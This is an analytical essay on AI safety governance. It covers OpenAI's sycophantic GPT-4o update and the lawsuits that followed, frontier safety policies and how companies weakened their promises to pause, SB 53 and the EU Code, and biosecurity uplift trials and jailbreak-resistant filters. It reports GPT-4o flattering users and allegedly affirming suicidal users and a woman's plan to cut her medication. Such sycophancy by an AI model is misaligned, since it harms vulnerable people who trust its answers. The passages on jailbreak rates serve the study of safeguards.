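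None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with deliberate misuse.

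OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and a few testers' impressions, and it chose the figures. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Users mocked it online, and on Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that it had become too sycophantic and annoying. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

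*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this explanation paper thin. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account and admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testers. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

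OpenAI already had people who understood sycophancy, but none of them had a measurement that could stop a release. They had only a vague unease to set against evidence that customers were pleased. The published research could have supplied that measurement before April.

### Embarrassment, research and legal risk

Embarrassment best explains why OpenAI withdrew the update. The paper by Sharma and colleagues had already been public for 18 months, but the company acted within three days of finishing the release. Withdrawing the update also cost little money, since OpenAI still had the old version and many users disliked the new one.

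Research probably had more influence on what OpenAI did afterwards. It had shown how to test for sycophancy and why user approval was a risky reward. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts meant to provoke them. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy could lower user satisfaction. The public failure had created an opportunity to use existing research, which resembles Kingdon's policy window. The reduction in sycophancy may also be the nearest thing in this case to costly adoption, although OpenAI said the new model had brought other gains, and it did not publish what it had lost.

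The lawsuits can't explain the withdrawal because they came after it, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected them. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, and Florida had become the first state to sue, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

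Many of the complaints concern GPT-4o in general, not just the April update, which lasted only a few days. Kristie Carrier alleges in one that ChatGPT kept affirming her daughter Alice's feelings instead of directing her to help, even though Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025. In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to reduce her medication and reassured her whenever she worried about it. RSE Magazine's *OpenAI poursuivie après le décès d'une femme épileptique* reports that she died in February 2026. If these accounts are accurate, the version OpenAI restored in April was also dangerously agreeable, and the rollback fixed only the most obvious part of the problem.

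The lawsuits put pressure on OpenAI's design and testing as well as its finances. The plaintiffs in the November cases say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week in May 2024 to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT worsened a manic episode, wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that another plaintiff wants safeguards against reinforcing delusions. OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people to help if they say they intend to harm themselves.

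Legal risk is a more plausible reason why OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The company first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but users who were attached to it protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model for good on 13 February 2026, after the lawsuits had accumulated. But OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day, so it also had a business reason to stop running an old model and little revenue to lose.

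The episode offers little basis for comparing companies. Every developer could read the same research, but OpenAI's competitors had no equally public failure that spring. They may have tested better, or relied less on users' clicks for commercial or technical reasons. The problem was not confined to OpenAI. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image far more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party the user claimed to be.

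### Advertising and two resignations

A company whose income depends on how often people come back has more to lose by making its assistant less flattering. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" the month before, telling staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This suggests that the commercial pressure behind the April mistake had returned within six months, though the article does not show that OpenAI made the model more flattering to meet that goal.

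On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. The company said it would label the advertisements and keep them separate from answers, that they would not influence the answers, and that it did not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spent on it.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned that day and explained why in an essay for the *New York Times*. Hitzig did not object to all advertising, since AI is expensive to run, but worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertisers would eventually profit from what they had said. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but thought it would come under growing pressure to break them,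 as Facebook had broken its early promises on privacy. Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use, probably by making the model more flattering.

This was a prediction about incentives, and Hitzig offered no evidence that advertisements had changed ChatGPT's answers. The worry is still reasonable, because in April 2025 OpenAI had misread users' approval even without advertisers to please. Hitzig proposed other ways to pay for free access, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace workers. If OpenAI did want advertising, Hitzig suggested giving an independent body real power over how the company used people's conversations.

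OpenAI went ahead with the test. A researcher who resigns alone has little bargaining power, unlike the thousands of Google employees who protested against Project Maven. The researcher loses any influence they had inside the company, but may gain some outside it if legislators or customers respond.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the same day as Hitzig's. He ran a team that researched safeguards against misuse and other harms. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He listed the work on sycophancy among the things he was glad to have done, and said he hoped to study poetry. The two resignations are different kinds of evidence, though news reports often put them together. Hitzig objected to a specific way of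 making money, while Sharma did not identify a decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse. His letter therefore shows that a senior safety researcher there was uneasy, but not what commercial pressure had changed.

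## Company safety policies that promise to hold back

When OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, it had not decided in advance how much sycophancy would stop a release. Companies use frontier safety policies to try to settle such questions early, for much larger dangers. The strongest policies include a promise to stop if the required safeguards are not ready.

Researchers proposed these policies in 2023. Within about eight months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted versions of them, and by 2025 some parts had become law. But by February 2026, all three companies had made their promise to stop depend partly on what their rivals do.

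### The proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the evaluator published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, lists five things that a good policy should cover:

- Limits: the test results that would show it may be unsafe to go on building more capable models.
- Protections: the safeguards that the company needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the company will catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
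- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't improve quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company is keeping to the policy, and how it will avoid changing the policy in haste or in secret.

METR credited much of the thinking behind these policies to Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped develop training on human feedback. METR hoped that people who feared a catastrophe and people who thought such fears premature could support the same policy, because a company would stop only if its tests found a danger. The policy works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new.

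The proposal also had to win over people who wanted all the companies to pause at once. An early essay in its favour, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that calls for a pause were too vague, while a good policy of this kind was concrete and a necessary first step. METR itself expected that voluntary commitments "will be insufficient". In October 2023, after complaints from readers, it edited its page to clarify that it did not see them as a substitute for regulation.

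METR also saw that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. From the start, it suggested that a policy could include an exception for this case. A developer could carry on if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

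### One threshold, from test to pause

METR's main example was biological weapons. A language model might one day guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes an expert. METR reasoned that the developer would then have to stop users from getting such help and stop thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that couldn't prevent misuse should not release the model, even to its own staff, and one that couldn't prevent theft should not build further models with the same ability.

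Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) turned this reasoning into a procedure:

1. Anthropic set a threshold. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Staff would test a new model thoroughly if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model they had fully tested. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so twice the computing power with methods twice as efficient would be enough. Six months of smaller improvements would also trigger a test.
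3. The testers had to show that the model was well below the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.
4. The company would then need defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to keep out thieves not working for a state. It expected the security to occupy 5–10% of its employees.
5. If the safeguards were not ready and no temporary measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. For any equally capable model still in training, it wrote that "we will pause training until" the required security was in place.

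The third step puts the burden of uncertainty on the company. Without it, managers could keep releasing models for as long as the tests were inconclusive, which may be a long time. The last step is the expensive one. If the security took three months to build, the company would wait longer than the seven weeks or so that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### From one company to sixteen

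Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general proposal. METR had already been consulting several organisations about the idea, and Anthropic later wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of METR's framework. The research therefore seems to have reached Anthropic through conversations between people who knew each other, as Haas would expect of an epistemic community.

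OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success for the "race to the top", but the companies may also have been responding to the same regulators, as Dubach argued. Footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provide some direct evidence of copying. In one, the company wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and in another it credited Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A company has little reason to credit rivals it didn't learn from. But a report format is easy to copy, so this is only weak evidence about whether one company would follow another into a pause.

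In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a similar promise to governments. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below its threshold. This was more specific than the promises several of them had made at the White House in 2023, but there was no penalty for breaking it.

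In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Not all of them signed the Seoul promise, so the figure does not measure how many companies kept it. Still, a practice that one company started in 2023 was common among large developers by 2025.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made these frameworks compulsory for large developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models, chooses safeguards and protects the weights. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within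 15 days.

Under SB 53, the company still decides where the thresholds lie and which safeguards are enough, and it does not have to stop if the safeguards are missing. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law adds a penalty for saying one thing and doing another. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A proven violation might cost a company more than the fine through lawsuits or lost customers.

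The European Union's rules go further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets regulators fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit.

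The Code is close to METR's idea because it includes a duty not to proceed. But each company writes its own limit, which European officials can challenge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Both sets of rules grew partly out of what the companies were already doing. Anthropic (2026) presents them, along with New York's RAISE Act, as evidence that its policy worked as intended. Critics had worried that laws modeled on company practice might contain only the duties that companies already find tolerable. SB 53 gives some support to both views, because lawmakers might not have had a workable model without the company policies, and they left the hardest choices to the companies.

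### Exceptions for rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

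The first of these changes was smaller than it sounds, because a powerful model with good safeguards could pass under either system. OpenAI's old ratings measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ones measure what the model can do before them. In the second, more important change, OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

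OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision brings "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, praises the attention to models that might act against the company's wishes while staff are using them internally. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work.

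The new framework's highest level was "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model would reach it if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to apply its framework to a coming model, Astra. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of its training but let part of the work on Astra continue under stricter controls. Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. But OpenAI had concluded only that Astra "may" be one, and it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. A rule like Anthropic's,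 which counts an inconclusive test as crossing the threshold, would have left OpenAI less room to continue. Even so, the threshold seems to have had some effect, because OpenAI added monitoring and security requirements once it judged that Astra might have crossed it.

Google DeepMind never promised as much. Its 2024 framework listed capabilities that it would test for and safeguards that it might then require. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that the company called the framework exploratory and expected it to change a great deal. When Google revised it in February 2025, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Google took this position a year before Anthropic did but attracted much less criticism,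 probably because it had promised less.

### Anthropic's retreat from pausing alone

Anthropic's first policy made the clearest promise. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The company imagined loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

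Anthropic began to adjust the details of its policy a year later. In October 2024 it admitted several small breaches. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that none of these breaches had created much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

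The same revision removed the threshold that had required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and obtain resources without human help, which was METR's second example in 2023. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally set, did not call for stronger safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the company also narrowed its security standard, so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated thieves among its own staff. It argued that a terrorist was more likely to get past the safeguards on a public model than to steal the weights.

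Each change has a reasonable explanation, and a company should be able to correct a badly set threshold. But the timing of the last change is awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

By then Anthropic had also widened its exception for cases involving rivals. It might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without proper safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

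The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divided the company's safeguards into those it planned to adopt regardless of what its rivals did and more ambitious ones that it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares what Anthropic promised to do under each version if its safeguards were not ready.

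| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival goes ahead without strong safeguards | Pause, unless it lowers its requirements and acknowledges the danger | No promised delay |

Anthropic's 2025 policy was to stop unless it invoked the exception, but since 2026 it has been free to continue unless one of two conditions applies: it is far ahead of other developers, or all its competitors are being careful. Even then, it has to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. Anthropic can rarely expect to be far ahead because the lead changes hands so often, and a single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second condition.

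The new promises of delay also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company promised to keep or improve the safeguards it had switched on in May 2025 against an earlier danger, that models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. The promise it gave up was about models more dangerous than any it had built at that point.

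### The reasons Anthropic gave

The main argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer study the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

The company gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. The second reason was that governments had done little and now cared more about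 competitiveness. The third was that a company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous tests are a weak reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy only required Anthropic to assume the worst, which it says it did. The ambiguity did damage its plan to persuade other companies and governments with clear evidence. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises not to proceed without security that nobody can build has promised to stop altogether, perhaps for years. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said it had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

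Company representatives were blunter about competition when they spoke to reporters. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the change as an end to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses tied himself to the mast because he expected to want to break free, and a promise to pause is likewise most useful when a company expects to be tempted to carry on. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

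The problem of careless rivals was not new, since METR had discussed it in 2023. Anthropic seems to have changed its estimate of how likely it was to face the problem and how much it would lose if it did. That looks more like a response to its interests than to new safety research. It also shows a limit to the race to the top. Other developers had copied Anthropic's documents and some of its safeguards, but Anthropic did not expect them to copy a pause.

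In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments from any developer were worthless. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

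Whether Anthropic broke a promise by removing the duty to pause depends on how one reads its old policy. The policy allowed for revisions, and the company followed its own procedure for making them. But a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the word "commitment" to mean that Anthropic would not remove the duty before it had ever applied.

In April 2026, after readers complained that parts of the policy were unclear, Anthropic added that it was free to pause in other circumstances too. By July, the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. The policy also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, the power to demand external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic now publishes these reports every three to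 six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. Anthropic specified that a model would not meet this test if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall rate the same. The company reasoned that progress would then probably continue at its existing pace. But the change means that AI could take over a large share of the research before this test triggered anything.

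### Separate documents for the law

In December 2026, Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic had written a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He took this as proof that the company would make one submission for the law and another "for real". The worry is that a company could satisfy regulators with a document that does not guide its decisions.

Anthropic openly keeps its own safety policy separate from its legal requirements. It explains in the policy that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in a particular way, and that it handles such requirements separately so that the policy can stay focused on the worst dangers. OpenAI has also separated the two since May 2026. It describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says its new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to legal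 requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

SB 53 penalises a company that breaks the framework it publishes under the law, so a cautious lawyer would include only promises the company can easily keep and leave the ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. Breaking the voluntary policy would probably be harder to punish, although a company that lied about its conduct could still face legal trouble. The law may therefore discourage bold promises like those that inspired it.

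But the legal document can also be stricter than the company's own policy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation under its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets levels for four risks, including harmful manipulation, and these match the four in the EU Code. The law seems to have brought back a risk that the company had dropped from its own policy. It is unclear how much this has changed what OpenAI's engineers do.

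### Early commitments and the forecast that they would not last

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the original proposal and later joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for starting with imperfect commitments. He compared AI with older industries, which took decades to develop mature methods. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, and drug regulators can demand trials that measure specific effects on health. AI companies are trying to prepare for models that do not exist yet, so they have no accidents to count and no proven safeguards to copy.

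Karnofsky concluded that companies should develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. He advised critics to worry less about whether a policy was rigorous and more about how often the company revised it and whether it eventually answered the important open questions.

By the first of these standards, Anthropic has done well. By July 2026 it had published nine versions of its policy, each with a list of changes. Some of the changes fixed real problems, and the company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. It put those safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". It did less well on the open questions, the hardest of which was what safeguards the most dangerous models would need. In 2023 Anthropic left this question for later, and in 2025 it still planned to add the details.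 In 2026 it decided that lists of required safeguards were too rigid, and asked developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

The comparison with products also has a weakness. Customers complain or leave when a company makes a product worse, but most of the people put at risk by a weaker safety policy are not the company's customers and may never hear about the change. Revising a policy will improve it only if someone with influence over the company objects when it gets worse.

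Critics had predicted that managers would discard any rule that became inconvenient, because no outsider could make a company keep its policy and developers depended on investors who expected a return on enormous spending. They also pointed out that Meta had published no such policy and seemed to have suffered nothing for it.

The critics were right about the most expensive promise, which was to stop even if competitors did not. All three companies weakened or qualified it, and Anthropic did so before keeping it had cost the company anything. Public criticism led to some clearer wording but did not restore the promise. Nine months later, investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares. The critics were too pessimistic about the other commitments. The companies kept their policies, tested their models and adopted some of the safeguards, and Meta published its own framework in 2025.

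Anthropic has also met some targets that it never promised to meet. Since February 2026 it has published a list of safety goals that it calls public aims, not "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a company can take a non-binding goal seriously, but this goal was a research project that did not require Anthropic to hold back a model.

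In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026). He does not name a test result that would lead the company to that conclusion, as METR had asked developers to do in 2023.

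## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before ever having to keep it, but it did apply a less drastic part of the same policy, which required stronger safeguards once tests could no longer rule out a danger. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help amateurs make biological weapons, so it added filters that used extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. It published figures for both effects, which makes this the clearest case of an evaluation leading a company to accept a measurable loss.

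In 2026 Anthropic also kept a model with unusual hacking skills off general sale for about four months. The delay probably cost the company more than the filters did, but it may also have waited because it was short of computing power or wanted the publicity of having a model considered too dangerous to sell.

### Testing whether a model helps a novice

A model can do well in an exam on viruses without being much use to someone planning an attack. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, experiments that measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them. A control group uses only the internet, while another group also uses the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative to access.

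Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired people through two outside firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a list of the necessary steps. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each assisted group's average score by the control group's.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
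|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, had an uplift of 1.53. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

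That reading was sensible because the groups were too small for the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 to mean much. If one person in the control group of nine had scored 23 points lower, the uplift would have passed 2.8. But with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4, which is below the upper limit. The trial could therefore reassure the company or leave it unsure, but it could not show by that measure that the model was dangerous.

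Anthropic's other tests also gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. The model exceeded Anthropic's threshold for concern on one of two long virology exercises and stayed below it on the other. But everyone in the uplift trial made mistakes serious enough to ruin their plans.

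Nobody knows how well such plans predict what a person could do in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this question three weeks after the release. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

### From a hotel room to Claude Opus 4

These tests had already delayed one release. In mid-February 2025, senior safety staff told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons. Anthropic planned to release the model within days. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

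Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, they offered to stay up all night and finish in 72 hours. Amodei told them they would do a bad job and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Anthropic reported that in its early 2025 tests, a model gave novices some help, but even the best plan contained fatal errors.

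Amodei called the delay "painful". It lasted only days, and the account comes largely from him, in a magazine profile. Still, managers agreed to it at an awkward moment, without knowing whether the tests would force them to wait much longer.

The results had a larger effect on Anthropic's next top model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved enough on the biology tests that the company decided to prepare stronger protections for the next model, whether or not it turned out to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company also wanted practice in running them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May, it was still unsure that the protections were necessary and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

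The main protection was a set of filters, separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and stop dangerous answers. Anthropic wrote rules about what to forbid and what to allow, used AI to generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. The company also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Anthropic says one of these limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to take a file as large as the weights.

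Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but did not give it the new protections, because its test results were lower. Both models had the same owner and regulators, and a wish for publicity or a fear of lawsuits would have applied to both, so the test results are the best explanation for the difference. Cost may also have mattered, since Sonnet is the cheaper line and a filter on it would probably have affected more requests. Legal duties explain little, because SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice came later.

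OpenAI took a similar step two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use websites and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could and added safeguards. The newsletter Generative AI for Curious People describes this as OpenAI following Anthropic. But both companies' written policies called for such safeguards, and their models were improving at about the same time, so OpenAI might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

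Other developers had less evidence to act on. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. OpenAI had published a study of GPT-4 and biological threats in January 2024, but its models had improved a great deal since then. A company can add safeguards without a trial, as OpenAI did, but a company that does not look for a danger is less likely to find a result that obliges it to spend money.

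### What the filters cost

The first prototype blocked so many harmless requests and used so much computing power that it was hard to use in a product. By February 2025 Anthropic's researchers had a version that used less computing power, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, and in January 2026 they published one that used much less.

| Filter | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
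|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more than without the filter |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

If a company spends $100 million a year running a model, the older filter would add about $24 million and the newer one about $1 million. Out of a million harmless requests, the older filter would block about 3,800 and the newer one about 500. Anthropic said it had reduced mistaken refusals before it put the filters on Opus 4, so its customers may have seen fewer refusals than the research figure.

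Anthropic's older filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. People in the field worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. One person found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic offered a reward for breaking the older filter. Nobody had found one for the newer filter after 1,700 hours of trying, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

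More safety research reduced the computing that the safeguards need. The older system used large filters on everything. The newer one starts with a check that takes very little computing and reads signals inside the model while it writes an answer, a technique that grew out of interpretability research. It sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the new system adds 3.5% as much computing as the old one did.

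Anthropic kept the filters on when they were expensive, which suggests that it was willing to pay for them. The narrow biology filter has been cheap since the beginning of 2026, so keeping it on is now much weaker evidence of that willingness. But at the beginning of 2026, the company was also about to need filters that covered many more subjects.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first. Epoch AI values this programme, Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model that a developer had initially withheld from the public since GPT-2,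 which OpenAI released in stages in 2019.

Fear of biological weapons does not seem to have been the deciding factor. People using Mythos Preview in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model. In another trial, experts judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the test results.

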